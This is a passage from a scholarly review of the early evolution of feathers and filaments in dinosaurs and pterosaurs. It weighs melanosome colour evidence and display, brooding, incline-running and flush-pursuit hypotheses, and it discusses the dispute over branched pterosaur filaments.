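Four years later a wider comparison weakened the conclusion about colour. *Melanosome evolution indicates a key physiological shift within feathered dinosaurs* (2014), by Quanguo Li, Julia Clarke and colleagues, compared melanosomes from 181 living species and 13 fossils of lizards, turtles, dinosaurs and pterosaurs. In birds and mammals, melanosomes vary widely in shape, and their shape is related to colour. In living lizards, turtles and crocodiles they vary little, and a round one may come from skin of almost any colour. The filament-covered fossils matched the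 living reptiles. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *New Research Revises Conventions for Deciphering Color in Dinosaurs* (2014), the melanosomes of *Sinosauropteryx* therefore cannot show whether it was brown, blackish or grey.

The evidence for bands doesn't depend on the match between shape and colour. If melanin is dense in one band and absent from the next, the animal had stripes of some kind, unless decay produced the gaps. The regular spacing of the bands makes that unlikely.

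Researchers are more confident about the colours of dinosaurs with vaned feathers, whose melanosomes vary as those of birds do. In 2010 another team, led by Quanguo Li, sampled one skeleton of *Anchiornis* at many points and reconstructed a grey body, a reddish crest on the head, and long white limb feathers with black tips. The tips would have formed rows of dark spots across the wing. In 2012 the same group found long, narrow melanosomes in orderly sheets in *Microraptor* and concluded that it was a glossy, iridescent black.

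*Caihong*, which lived about 161 million years ago, is the oldest dinosaur with evidence of iridescence. Its feathers contain flat structures similar in form to the platelet-shaped melanosomes that give some living birds bright iridescent colours. Hu, Clarke and colleagues (2018), in *A bony-crested Jurassic dinosaur with evidence of iridescent plumage*, interpret these structures as melanosomes. The animal also had a pair of bony crests in front of its eyes and large tail feathers with asymmetric vanes. The crests make signalling more plausible because they are ornaments in a different tissue and don't have to be inferred from pigment.

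### Why melanosomes became more varied

Li, Clarke and their colleagues found that the variety of melanosome shapes in the line leading to birds rose abruptly, close to where vaned feathers first appear. We would expect this rise if feathers became signals at that point, because selection should then have widened the range of colours.

The 2014 team proposed a physiological explanation. In vertebrates, a set of hormones and receptors called the melanocortin system affects melanin colouring, appetite, the stress response, reproduction and metabolic rate, so a change in one gene can alter several of these traits at once (pleiotropy). Among living animals, only birds and mammals have both highly varied melanosomes and a high metabolic rate, and they acquired the high rate independently. The team suggested that similar changes in the melanocortin system happened in both lines, in which case new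 melanosome shapes could have been a by-product of a faster metabolism.

Clarke suggested that signalling and sexual selection may have become more important and affected physiology as a side effect, or that a change in physiology may have come just before the change in colour. She called both ideas speculative. Xu and Barrett point out that the explanations are compatible.

The physiological explanation could also weaken the insulation view. Benton and colleagues place both the rise in metabolism and the origin of filaments in the Early Triassic. If the melanosomes record the first large rise, it came tens of millions of years later, after filaments had appeared, and the animals with the earliest coats produced less heat than the insulation view needs. But the melanosomes may record only a further step in an increase that began long before, and their shape alone cannot show which of these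 happened.

The abruptness is also uncertain. The 2014 survey added only 13 fossils to the published data, and the filament-covered animals among them represent a large part of the family tree. Finding varied melanosomes in just one such animal would make the change look less abrupt, and *Tupandactylus* may be an example.

### The pterosaur *Tupandactylus*

*Tupandactylus* was a Brazilian pterosaur of the Early Cretaceous with a huge crest of skin on its head. *Pterosaur melanosomes support signalling functions for early feathers* (Cincotta, Nicolaï and colleagues, 2022) describes the back part of one skull, preserved on five slabs of limestone. Two kinds of outgrowth surround a bony spur behind the crest: unbranched filaments about 30 mm long, and structures only 2 to 5 mm long with short side-branches along almost the whole length of a central shaft. The crest has no filaments, but its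 skin fibres survive.

Cincotta and colleagues took 22 samples of these tissues and two of the surrounding rock. The tissues were full of melanosomes, and the rock had none. They measured 2,994 melanosomes, which had the following average sizes.

| Tissue | Number measured | Length × width (nanometres) | Length ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbranched filaments | 406 | 848 × 255 | 3.3 |
| Branched outgrowths | 878 | 794 × 303 | 2.6 |
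| Skin fibres between crest and spur | 786 | 835 × 371 | 2.3 |
| Skin fibres at the back of the crest | 693 | 702 × 344 | 2.0 |
| Skin fibres at the top of the crest | 231 | 649 × 400 | 1.6 |

The filaments contain the most elongated melanosomes, and the top of the crest contains the roundest. An analysis of variance gave a probability below 0.0001 that chance alone would produce such large differences. The published test statistic implies that tissue type accounts for about 38% of the variation. The rest is variation within each tissue, so the groups overlap a good deal. The test also treats each melanosome as an independent observation, although all 1,284 from the filaments and branched outgrowths came from six outgrowths on one animal. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the test implies, though the trend from filament to skin is regular.

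The argument from these measurements to signalling has four steps:

1. Living birds and mammals have more varied melanosomes in their feathers or hair than in their skin, and the extra shapes go with extra colours. *Tupandactylus* follows the same pattern, with elongated melanosomes in its filaments but not in its skin.
2. The different shapes in the unbranched and branched outgrowths suggest that the two had different visible colours, though Cincotta and colleagues do not say which.
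3. The animal must have had genes that control melanosome shape separately in different tissues. In living animals, elongated melanosomes form when α-MSH, a hormone of the melanocortin system, acts earlier or when cells make more of the protein scaffold on which eumelanin builds up.
4. If the common ancestor of pterosaurs and dinosaurs already had this control, then the use of feather colour in visual communication may go back to the Triassic.

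Only the fourth step concerns early feathers, and it depends on an ancestral-state estimate, which uses descendants and the shape of their family tree to calculate what an extinct ancestor was probably like. Cincotta and colleagues sorted body coverings into six types, from scales to closed vanes, and compared four models of how often one type changes into another. In the best model, a covering could change only to the next type in the sequence. The best-supported result, with 84% of the statistical weight, was that the common ancestor had filaments. Unbranched filaments, tufts and brush-like filaments were about equally likely. In a second estimate, the simplest explanation was that the ancestor already had melanosomes of several shapes.

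The weight of 84% measures how one result compares with the others that they tested, not the probability that the ancestor had filaments. Both estimates assume that pterosaur filaments are feathers, which other researchers dispute. Cincotta and colleagues themselves describe two alternatives. Pterosaurs and theropods may have evolved the control of melanosome shape separately, or the genes may be ancestral but each group began to use them in this way on its own. In either case, *Tupandactylus* is evidence about pterosaurs but not about the first feathered dinosaurs.

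Other fossils do not fit the ancestral estimate well. Earlier studies of pterosaurs, including one of another *Tupandactylus* specimen, found only rounded or oval melanosomes. Cincotta and colleagues suggest that the earlier *Tupandactylus* study may have used too few samples. *Sinosauropteryx* and *Beipiaosaurus* also have a limited range of melanosome shapes. If their distant ancestors could already vary the melanosomes in their filaments, their lineages either lost that ability or made little use of it.

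### Display as a bridge between filament and vane

The more modest version of the signalling view starts by applying Mivart's objection to the vane. Filaments can insulate, and a stiff vane can push against air, but a feather halfway between them seems to do neither job well.

Persons and Currie (2019), in *Feather evolution exemplifies sexually selected bridges across the adaptive landscape*, describe the gap between insulating filaments and flight feathers using the adaptive landscape, a metaphor from genetics. Each point in the landscape stands for a possible form of an animal, and its height stands for how well that form survives and reproduces. Natural selection moves a population uphill and then holds it on the nearest peak, even if a higher one lies across a valley. Insulating filaments are on one peak and flight feathers are on another. A population can usually leave its peak only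 when the environment changes and reshapes the landscape.

Persons and Currie propose that sexual selection can provide a path across without any such change. If animals prefer mates with more conspicuous feathers, each small increase in size, flatness or stiffness brings more offspring, regardless of its effect on warmth or movement. Showy fans on the arms and tail could have evolved this way over many generations. Once large, flat, stiff feathers existed, animals that leapt or glided would have benefited from them, and natural selection could then have adapted them for flight. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the vane would be an adaptation for display and an exaptation for flight.

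This proposal explains why a flat surface would be useful before flight. A vane holds its barbs in one plane, so it can carry a sharp-edged spot or bar, and the animal can turn its broad face towards a viewer. The spangles of *Anchiornis* are marks like these. Loose filaments can form bands across the body, as in *Sinosauropteryx*, but not a clean mark within a single feather.

Mechanical models add some support. *Caudipteryx* and its relatives had vaned arm feathers more than 100 mm long. *The wings before the bird* (2016), which tested several uses of flapping arms, concluded that these animals could not fly under their own power or use their wings to help them run up steep slopes. Their vanes were also symmetric and would have been unstable in moving air. Large feathers that helped little with movement probably had another use, and the study names display and brooding as likely ones. These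 results count against flight as the first use of the vane, but they do not show whether that use was display or brooding.

Sexual selection often produces differences between males and females, so the proposal also predicts such differences in dinosaur feathers. In Lyle's *Sex appeal helped dinosaurs take flight* (2019), a University of Alberta news article, Persons acknowledges that researchers have no definitive example but expects them to find one.

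### Whether coloured feathers evolved as signals

A coloured feather is not necessarily a signal. Melanin also strengthens feathers, and hormonal changes can alter it as a side effect. Even a pattern that selection favoured for its appearance may have been camouflage rather than display.

The color pattern of *Sinosauropteryx*, the first filamentous dinosaur whose pattern is known, supports camouflage at least as well as display. In 2017 Fiann Smithwick and colleagues mapped its pigment and found a dark back and a pale underside. This arrangement, called countershading, is common in living animals and makes them harder to see by offsetting the shadow that the body casts on its own belly. The dark area ended high on the flank, a position that works best under direct sunlight in open country. Smithwick's team also found a dark stripe across the eye and interpreted the tail bands as possible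 camouflage. The bands could also have been for display, since stripes can either break up an outline or draw attention to a moving tail.

Researchers have had the same difficulty with early birds. Li, Clarke and colleagues (2018), in *Elaborate plumage patterning in a Cretaceous bird*, described a *Confuciusornis* with small spots on its wings, crest and throat. They compared it with living birds and judged that the spots were probably camouflage, but could not rule out sexual signalling. Another proposal, in *Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs*, is that contrasting patterns on the arms startled hidden prey into the open.

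Iridescence is harder to explain as concealment, because a surface that flashes when the animal moves tends to reveal it. Many living birds use iridescent colours in courtship and territorial disputes. The iridescent *Microraptor* and *Caihong* are therefore better evidence of signalling than any brown or spotted animal. But both had vaned feathers and belonged to lines close to birds, so neither is evidence about the first filaments.

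The colour evidence has a more basic weakness as support for the bolder version of the signalling view. Many living lizards are brightly coloured without any filaments, because their skin contains other pigment cells besides those that make melanin. A coat of filaments would hide those colours. Cincotta and colleagues suggest that the wider range of melanosome shapes may have been a response to the loss of those other pigment cells as hair and feathers evolved. If so, pigmented filaments restored colours that the coat had covered up. Selection would then have favoured colour in animals that already had a coat for warmth, and their melanosomes would look the same as if display had come first. The best evidence for the bolder view is where the filaments are, as in the tail crest of *Sciurumimus*, but a crest can also be what remains of a fuller coat that decayed elsewhere.

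Evidence of sex differences comes from birds of the Early Cretaceous, long after vaned feathers had appeared. *Hyperelongate ornamental tail feathers in a new early Cretaceous enantiornithine bird* (Clark, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes *Plumadraco*, whose two tail feathers were 293 mm long on a body of 149 mm. The feathers would have caused drag without forming a useful flight surface, so display is the most likely explanation. In *Confuciusornis* and *Protopteryx*, both known from many specimens, about 40–60% of individuals have long tail feathers of this type, and one would expect a share near half if only one sex grew them.

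Other factors, such as moulting or differences in age, could produce the same proportion of birds with these tail feathers, although some of the birds grew them before they were sexually mature. Clark and colleagues regard their specimen as a male, partly because having dull females is an advantage for birds that nest on open ground, but the proportion doesn't show which sex had the ornament. Many researchers treat these feathers as male, and Li, Hu and colleagues used a pair of them to infer that their crested bird was probably male and that sexual selection had shaped its crest. Their inference about the crest therefore depends on the unproven inference that the tail feathers were male.

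The lack of known sex differences in other dinosaurs is not strong evidence against signalling either. Males and females can both signal to rivals or mates, and the sexes look alike in many living bird species. According to *Different modes of evolution in males and females generate dichromatism in fairy-wrens*, songbirds and their relatives have switched between having similar and different sexes at least 150 times. A difference can also arise because females became duller, in which case it would be no evidence of why males were bright.

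Even in living birds, an obvious ornament may not do what it seems to do. The male capercaillie, a large grouse, fans a dark tail with white patches when it displays to females. *A lot of variation and asymmetry in the white patches* (2026) reports that the patches vary greatly among males but are not associated with mate choice. They may matter to rivals or may have mattered to females in the past, and biologists can test these possibilities by watching more birds.

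## The case that wing feathers first helped in hunting, running or brooding

Over the past fifty years, researchers have suggested several uses besides display for a wing too small to fly with. It may have helped its owner catch prey, keep its balance, climb slopes or cover its eggs. These four proposals are all about the vaned feather, so none of them explains the older filaments.

### The wings of *Caudipteryx*

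Most tests of these ideas use *Caudipteryx*, because its skeleton and plumage are well known and it belongs to the oviraptorosaurs, the earliest branch of the pennaraptorans. It weighed about 5 kg and had long legs, a long neck and short arms. Its symmetrical vaned feathers grew only on the hands and at the tip of the tail, and no specimen preserves hooklets on them. Each wing was about 24 cm long.

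*Caudipteryx* is an imperfect stand-in for the first animals with vaned feathers. It lived about 125 million years ago, roughly 35 million years after the oldest known vaned feathers, and its arms were short even for an oviraptorosaur. The comparison also assumes that its ancestors never flew, which some researchers dispute.

### Nets, pounces and leaps

The insect trap in Gould and Vrba's scenario came from Ostrom, who proposed in the 1970s that a running dinosaur swept its feathered arms like nets to catch insects. His idea predicts a broad, unbroken surface near the end of the arm, which *Caudipteryx* had. It also predicts long arms that reach well forward and strong muscles to bring them together.

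*Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs* (2024), by a team led from Seoul, compares ten proposals for how the small wing was first used. Against the proposal that it helped catch insects, the team objects that early pennaraptorans had short arms and long necks, so their jaws would have reached an insect more easily than their hands. Their shoulders also allowed only a limited sweep of the arms. The team favours a rival proposal, but anyone can check these objections against the skeleton.

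Garner, Taylor and Thomas proposed in 1999 that the ancestors of birds ambushed prey from raised perches and used their feathers to steer as they dropped. Even a surface that gives no useful lift creates drag, so a small wing at the end of an arm could turn the body during a fall. The proposal predicts that these ancestors could climb and perch, but the earliest pennaraptorans lack the strongly curved claws of tree-climbing lizards.

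Caple, Balda and Willis proposed in 1983 that running animals leapt at flying insects with their arms spread. Small wings would hardly have lengthened the leap, but the 1983 calculations suggested that the wings could control the body's pitch and roll, making catches more likely. This hypothesis requires only that the animal ran well, so it fits *Caudipteryx* better than the perching idea does.

Another suggestion, from 2011, is that predators stood on larger prey, flapping to stay on top and spreading their wings around the animal to block its escape. This fits dromaeosaurs, which had large hooked claws on their feet, but *Caudipteryx* had no such claws and probably ate mainly plants.

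The Seoul team points out that an animal hunting by net, pounce or leap would benefit from dull plumage, since it has to get close unseen. *Caudipteryx* had light and dark bands on its tail. These bands are weak evidence against the three proposals, because an animal can hunt by stealth and still have markings that help it in courtship.

### Running with the wings spread

Spread wings produce some lift in a running animal, and a few researchers have suggested that early birds ran and flapped faster and faster until they left the ground. We can write the lift as a share of body weight:

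share of weight carried = ½ × air density × lift coefficient × wing area × (speed of the air over the wing)² ÷ body weight

Talori, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Winged forelimbs of the small theropod dinosaur Caudipteryx*, calculated the lift on an animal running with its wings held out and still. At 8 m/s, their estimate of its top speed, the two wings together produced about 1.4 N of lift, or about 3% of the animal's 49 N weight. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the same wings would have had to meet the air at about 47 m/s (170 km/h) to carry its full weight.

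Talori and colleagues also built a robot with wings of the same proportions and placed it in an airstream. At 6 m/s it produced 0.55 N of lift, somewhat less than calculated, and 0.29 N of drag. A computer simulation of the wing in several positions of a downstroke gave less than 0.05 N of forward thrust per wing, too little to affect the animal's movement. They did not model true flapping, or the use of one wing at a time for braking and turning.

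*The wings before the bird* included flapping in its analysis of 45 specimens of dinosaurs and early birds, and found that *Caudipteryx* could neither fly nor use its wings to climb steep slopes. It made generous assumptions throughout, such as giving the animals the muscle power of living birds and using wing areas at the top of the plausible range. Even so, no animal outside the paravians reached the force needed for flap-running or a leaping take-off. *Caudipteryx* carried 631 to 863 N per square metre of wing and *Archaeopteryx* only 36 to 70 N, so at the same speed and lift coefficient, the wings of *Archaeopteryx* would have supported 9 to 24 times as large a share of its weight.

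Flapping might have begun without any benefit. In 2019 another team led by Talori modelled *Caudipteryx* as a set of masses joined by springs and found that the jolting of a run at about 2.5 to 5.8 m/s would have shaken its wings up and down. The team checked this with a life-size robot on a treadmill and with young ostriches wearing artificial wings, according to Science News' *A dinosaur’s running gait may reveal insights*. Longer feathers gave the ostriches more lift, though never nearly enough to take off. John Hutchinson, who studies animal movement, was not convinced that the wings must have flapped, since a running animal could have held its arms against its body. A motion that uses energy and produces almost no force would not in itself favour larger wings.

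### Running up slopes

The best-known answer to Mivart's question about half a wing comes from living birds. In 2003 the biologist Kenneth Dial reported that chukar partridge chicks too young to fly escape up steep surfaces by flapping their half-grown wings as they run, which he called wing-assisted incline running. He compared normal chicks with others whose wing feathers he had trimmed or plucked. The normal chicks climbed much steeper slopes, up to 105 degrees, which is past vertical. On slopes of up to 45 degrees, the normal chicks used only their legs. The wings seem to help mainly by lifting the bird, although Dial at first thought they pressed its feet against the slope.

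A growing wing is useful at every stage, and steeper slopes require more force from it. According to the measurements collected in *The wings before the bird*, chicks less than a week old and lighter than 20 g flap with a force of 6–10% of their body weight. This lets them climb slopes slightly steeper than the 55–60 degrees they can manage with their legs alone. Slopes close to vertical require at least 50% of body weight. Birds heavier than about 0.8 kg struggle on these slopes, and *Caudipteryx* weighed about six times as much.

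Even at full running speed, its wings also produced less force for its weight than those of a chick a few days old. Another obstacle is that early pennaraptorans lacked the arrangement of shoulder muscle and bone that lets modern birds raise their wings quickly and powerfully. Philip Senter has argued that even *Archaeopteryx* lacked it. The force calculations do allow for incline running in small animals with large wings, such as *Microraptor* and *Archaeopteryx*.

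*Flapping before Flight* (2016) supports Dial's idea by noting that birds from many parts of the family tree flap their wings to run up slopes, so the common ancestor of all birds that flap to fly could probably do it too. The review *Reconstructing dinosaur locomotion* (2025) argues that incline running is highly likely to have made even the smallest wings useful, citing the resemblance between how wings grow in living birds and how they evolved in theropods.

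Neither argument applies to the first vaned feathers, because the common ancestor of flapping birds already had working wings. A partridge chick inherits its shoulder, muscles and nerves from birds that fly, while *Caudipteryx* had no comparable inheritance. Incline running is a plausible explanation of how light animals close to the origin of birds came to use their wings more powerfully, but it probably does not explain why their ancestors had vaned feathers.

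### Covering eggs

Hopp and Orsen proposed in 2004 that long feathers on the arms and tail evolved to cover eggs and chicks, either to warm or to shade them. Brooding needs no speed or muscle power. A body can cover only part of a large clutch, so the arms and their feathers have to cover the rest, and slightly longer feathers cover slightly more. The stiff shaft of a vaned feather would hold it out beyond the arm, whereas soft filaments would droop.

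Several oviraptorosaurs died crouched over their nests. The best known, a *Citipati* from Mongolia, has its arms spread around its eggs. The Seoul team notes that palaeontologists have found repeated examples of brooding dinosaurs only among the pennaraptorans, the group with vaned feathers. However, the *Citipati* skeleton preserves no feathers and is roughly 50 million years younger than *Caudipteryx*. It shows how an animal that had probably inherited vaned feathers sat on its eggs, but not that brooding produced those feathers, since filaments would also have kept eggs warm.

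The feathers of young animals are a better test. Only adults needed wing feathers if they were for brooding, but young animals should have had them too, and might have needed them more, if they were for hunting or escaping up slopes. *The wings before the bird* notes that hatchlings and young juveniles of non-avian theropods had less developed vaned feathers than adults. This fits brooding or display to mates, and counts against the idea that young dinosaurs flapped their wings to run up slopes, as partridge chicks do. However, very few fossils of young animals preserve feathers, and the young might not have needed a full wing to catch small insects or climb gentle slopes.

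### Startling prey into the open

Some living birds frighten insects into moving and then chase them, a method ornithologists call flush-pursuit. The painted redstart, a small American warbler, spreads its wings and fans its tail to show white patches. The greater roadrunner and the northern mockingbird make similar displays on the ground. These displays exploit an escape reaction that usually protects the insect. A grasshopper sees too poorly to judge exactly how large or near an approaching animal is, or what kind it is, so it jumps when something dark expands quickly in its view. In Scientific American's *Robotic Dinosaur Tests How Dinos (and Birds) Got Wings*, the ornithologist Piotr Jablonski says the insects that fall for the display "are actually flying into their own death". Jumping is still the better response overall, because only a small proportion of birds hunt by flushing.

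Jablonski is a member of the Seoul team, which proposes that early pennaraptorans hunted in the same way:

1. The dinosaur suddenly spreads its feathered arms or raises its tail, and hidden prey breaks cover.
2. It runs after the prey and uses the same feathers to steer, brake or keep its balance.
3. It seizes the prey with a quick thrust of its long neck, or perhaps with its feet or hands.

A larger wing would startle more prey and so lead to more chases, in which a larger, stiffer wing would be more useful for steering. Selection for startling and selection for steering would therefore reinforce each other. The proposal predicts feathers at the ends of the arms, where they move farthest during a display, as well as tail feathers, contrasting patches, and similar plumage in both sexes.

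To test the first step, the team built a wheeled aluminium robot the size of *Caudipteryx*, covered it in black felt and gave it detachable wings of black paper. Nobody knows exactly how far *Caudipteryx* could move its arms, because the fossils are crushed, so the team estimated the range from a more primitive theropod and a more birdlike one. The robot opened its arms in 0.42 seconds, paused for 0.2 seconds and closed them in 0.42 seconds. The researchers placed it in front of wild male grasshoppers on two paths in South Korea, starting at a distance and moving it closer if the insect stayed put.

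| Trial | What the grasshopper met | How many fled |
|---|---|---|
| Wings, from 100 cm down to 20 cm | Motor noise without movement | 2 of 46 (4%) |
| | Moving arms without feathers | 20 of 43 (47%) |
| | Moving arms with wings at the ends | 42 of 45 (93%) |
| Position of the wings, at 35 cm | Arms without feathers | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| | Wings close to the body | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| | Wings at the ends of the arms | 27 of 30 (90%) |
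| Contrast, at 40 cm | Plain black wings | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| | Black wings with white patches | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Tail, at 80 cm and then 60 cm | No tail feathers | 0 of 30 |
| | Tail feathers as large as the fossil's | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| | Tail feathers with twice that area | 27 of 48 (56%) |

The wings also made insects flee sooner. In the first trial, 10 of the 45 grasshoppers facing a winged robot fled while it was at least 60 cm away, compared with 1 of the 43 facing bare arms. Most of the effect came from opening the wings, since folding them alone made 7 of 20 insects flee.

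These comparisons are reliable within each trial, but the percentages vary a good deal between trials. Plain black wings made only 3 of 30 grasshoppers flee at 40 cm in the contrast trial, whereas 25 of 45 had fled by that distance in the first trial. Weather, place or the number of earlier displays might explain the difference. The trials are therefore better evidence that wings help, and that their position and pattern matter, than they are for any particular success rate.

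The team then looked for the same effect in the insect's nerves. Grasshoppers have a large nerve cell behind each eye that responds to approaching objects and signals a second cell, which runs to the muscles used in jumping. The faster the second cell fires, the more likely the insect is to jump. The researchers fixed three grasshoppers in front of a screen, placed an electrode on the nerve cord in the neck, and played animations of a displaying *Caudipteryx* with and without wings. Each insect saw each version six times.

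The cell fired in two bursts, one as the arms opened and a smaller one as they closed, and both were stronger when the animal had wings. In the first 25 milliseconds it fired about 6.6 times on average with wings and 4.4 times without. But in one of the three insects, the opening burst was almost the same in both conditions. Repeated recordings from the same insect don't make up for having only three insects, so this experiment mainly supports the field trials by suggesting how the effect works.

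### Doubts about flushing

The experiments show that a small feathered wing would have frightened a grasshopper, but not that any dinosaur used one this way. In Live Science's *Scientists say their robot dinosaur could help explain the evolution of wings*, the palaeontologist Jingmai O'Connor points out that there is no evidence that flightless dinosaurs with small wings ate insects. Her 2019 survey of fossils found that *Caudipteryx* ate mostly plants and that *Anchiornis* ate mainly lizards and fish. Fion Ma, another palaeontologist, replies that stomach contents rarely survive and that some of these animals probably ate whatever they could catch. She would like the experiment repeated with lizards. That would be a demanding test, because the proposal works best on prey that cannot judge a predator accurately.

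In Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Build a Robot Dinosaur to Probe the Mystery of Tiny Wings*, Michael Benton suggests that the first animals with vaned feathers may have used them to glide from place to place. He says these feathers are well suited to forming an unbroken surface, comparable to those some lizards and mammals use to glide. *Caudipteryx* itself could not have glided, since Talori and colleagues calculate that it would have plummeted. A smaller ancestor with larger wings might have been able to glide, but nobody has found such an animal at the base of the pennaraptorans.

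Steve Brusatte, quoted in the same article, asks how anyone could prove the flushing idea with fossils. The argument uses living grasshoppers and roadrunners as stand-ins for extinct prey and hunters. The comparison is fairly safe for the prey, because grasshoppers and their relatives are an ancient group and the nerve circuit is simple and widespread among insects. It is much weaker for the hunters. The robot never chased or caught anything, and the grasshoppers were sitting on open paths instead of hiding in vegetation, where a flushing display would be most useful. The team treats the resemblance to living birds only as an analogy.

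The flush-pursuit proposal is also hard to refute because it covers so many behaviours. The Seoul team scored it against seven features of early pennaraptorans and found that it matched all of them, while every rival hypothesis failed on at least one or made no prediction about it. But flush-pursuit includes the steering, leaping and pouncing in those rival hypotheses, so it also matches the features they explain. The team accepts that feathers and colours may first have evolved for something other than hunting and later become useful for flushing prey.

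In 2026 some of the same researchers broadened the claim in *Display functions of dinosaur proto-wings before powered flight*. Park, Son and colleagues showed computer animations of early pennaraptoran displays to animals with a well-studied visual pathway and measured how the nerves responded. Wings and feathered tails made the displays more effective across a range of movements the skeleton would have allowed. They conclude that early vaned feathers served several kinds of signalling and that evolution later co-opted them for use in the air. The work is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

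The wider range of movements is useful because the 2024 result could have depended on the one display the robot performed. The inference from flushing prey to signalling in general is less secure. The response of a nerve cell that detects approaching objects can show that a wing makes a movement more visible, but not that a mate would have found the wing attractive or that a rival would have backed down. Science News' *If wings came before flight, what were they for?* presents the work as a sign that early wings helped in hunting, which is the narrower reading.

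### Small forces before flight

The calculations for *Caudipteryx* rule out flight and make any help with running unlikely. They do not rule out every aerodynamic use, because turning the body in air takes far less force than lifting it.

As a rough example, suppose that *Caudipteryx* leaps while running at 8 m/s and stays in the air for 0.3 seconds, rising about 11 cm. The 1.4 N of lift from both wings would raise the top of the leap by only about 3 mm. Now suppose that it angles its wings so that only one produces lift, 0.7 N acting about 17 cm from the middle of the body. If the body's resistance to rolling (its moment of inertia) is about 0.03 kg m², a guess from its general proportions, the animal would roll about 10 degrees before it landed. If one wing pushed up and the other down, it would roll about twice as far. This might help an animal that had stumbled or was chasing something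 that kept changing direction.

Living ostriches apparently use their wings when they turn, although they are far too heavy to fly. *The wings before the bird* also treats braking and balancing as possible uses of early wings, because neither requires the wing to carry a fixed share of the animal's weight. But no one has shown that the wings of *Caudipteryx* improved its turning, and an animal in mid-leap can also right itself by moving its legs and tail. If wings did help, the benefit would have grown with the size and stiffness of the feathers, so selection could have acted on even a slight advantage.

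How we describe the later change of function depends on what the first vanes were for. If they were for display or for covering eggs, they were exaptations for every use that involved the air. If they were for balance or steering, selection was shaping them to push against air before any of these animals could fly. The wing would still be an exaptation for flight, but the change would have been smaller, from controlling the body on the ground to supporting it in the air.

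## Whether the filaments of pterosaurs and dinosaurs have one origin

How often filaments arose affects what we can infer about their use before vaned feathers evolved. They occur in pterosaurs, ornithischians and theropods, but large scaly groups lie between these animals on the family tree. Either all three groups inherited filaments from one Triassic ancestor, or several lines evolved them separately.

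If the filaments of pterosaurs and dinosaurs have one origin, they first grew on a small Triassic reptile that was neither a pterosaur nor a dinosaur. Any explanation of their first function has to fit that animal, and the argument about rising metabolism in the Early Triassic applies to it directly.

If filaments had several origins, their first functions may have differed. Pterosaur filaments might first have smoothed the flow of air over the body, the bristles on the tail of *Psittacosaurus* might have been ornaments, and theropod filaments might have been insulation. But several origins would also give researchers separate cases to compare. Xu and Barrett note that all the pterosaurs and ornithischians with known filaments were small. If small animals repeatedly acquired filaments while large ones did not, that would support the view that filaments first served as insulation better than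 a single origin could.

### What each scenario must explain

Xu and Barrett point out that if filaments evolved only once, near the base of Avemetatarsalia, they must have been lost many times afterward. Most ornithischians had extensive scales, sauropodomorphs probably did too, and some pterosaurs show no clear covering. Large bodies or warm habitats might explain some of the losses. Early filaments may also have grown in a way that made them easier to lose than modern feathers.

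In the late-origin scenario, true feathers arose within the tetanurans, a large theropod subgroup that includes *Sciurumimus*, the tyrannosaurs and birds. Xu and Barrett put this in the Early Jurassic. Pterosaurs and ornithischians would have evolved their filaments separately, so proponents have to explain why several lines produced such similar structures at different times. If the scenario is right, a close enough look should reveal differences in structure or growth between those filaments and feathers.

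Two kinds of evidence bear on whether the filaments are homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor. The first is how similar they are in detail. Xu and Barrett judge that the filaments of ornithischians and pterosaurs resemble simple feathers more than any modified scale, mainly because no known reptile scale branches. The second is how the filaments are distributed on the family tree. Xu and Barrett think the fossil record is too incomplete for this evidence to settle the question, partly because nobody has found skin from several early relatives of dinosaurs.

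### Branched filaments on pterosaurs

Most of the argument about how similar the filaments are concerns two small pterosaurs from China, 165 to 160 million years old. Both are anurognathids, which palaeontologists think hunted insects in flight. In *Pterosaur integumentary structures with complex feather-like branching*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2018) sorted the pterosaurs' filaments into four forms.

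| Form | Length | Where it grew | Found on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single filament | 3.5–12.8 mm | Head, body, limbs and tail | Both animals |
| Thick filament ending in a brush of thinner ones | 2.0–13.8 mm for the thick part | Neck, upper forelimb, foot and base of tail | One animal |
| Central filament with short side-branches near its middle | 4.5–7.0 mm | Head | One animal |
| Tuft of filaments spreading from the base | 2.5–8.0 mm | Wing membranes | Both animals |

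The tufts match the downy tufts of theropods such as *Sinornithosaurus* and *Dilong*. The filaments with side-branches resemble the bristles around the faces of living birds but match nothing found on a dinosaur. Samples from one animal contained densely packed bodies about 0.7 by 0.3 micrometres, which Yang and colleagues identified as melanosomes. The infrared signals resembled those of feathers and human hair. The keratin signal was closer to that of mammal hair keratin than to that of the main feather keratin, though they point out that fossilisation can alter the shape of such proteins.

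The pterosaur specialists David Unwin and David Martill rejected this reading in *No protofeathers on pterosaurs* (2020). They argued that the branched structures were the remains of fibres from inside the wing. A pterosaur's wing was a sheet of skin stiffened by fibres called aktinofibrils, each a bundle of finer strands. A bundle that came apart as the animal decayed could look like a branched filament, and so could overlapping strands. They attributed the melanosomes and keratin to contamination from the surrounding skin. They also pointed out that other anurognathids had only unbranched filaments, and argued that even if the branching were real, it was too simple to establish a relationship to feathers.

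Yang et al. (2020) replied that decay would not have produced a different kind of branching in each part of the body. Decay should also have left filaments at every stage of fraying, but the fossils have a few distinct forms. The melanosomes and the keratin signal occur inside the filaments and not in the surrounding rock. When pigmented skin fossilises, its melanosomes usually lie loose instead of embedded in keratin.

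These replies work well for the filaments on the head and neck, where there were no wing fibres to decay. They are weaker for the tufts, which grew on the wing membranes, where the fibres would have been. Yang's team answers that the tufts are wavy and evenly spaced, extend past the edge of the membrane, and look identical to branched filaments elsewhere on the body. That last point is hard to reconcile with the argument that each branched form was confined to its own region. Unwin had told The Scientist in 2018 that the lack of reported wing fibres troubled him. Yang and colleagues did report fibres, but only in the membrane at the rear of one animal.

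The evidence for the other branched forms is also limited. The side-branched form is known from five clear filaments on one head, and the brushes come from one animal. *Tupandactylus* adds a third specimen with branched outgrowths. Xu and Barrett want the branching better documented in both pterosaurs and ornithischians, because fossilisation can create branching patterns.

Even if the reports of branching turned out to be wrong, pterosaurs would still have had filaments. Unwin and Martill accept unbranched ones in their comparison with other anurognathids. But a single strand is so simple that it is weak evidence of common descent. The palaeontologist Chris Bennett made this point to The Scientist, noting that spiders, caterpillars and moths have also evolved hair-like coverings.

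### Scales and filaments on the same animal

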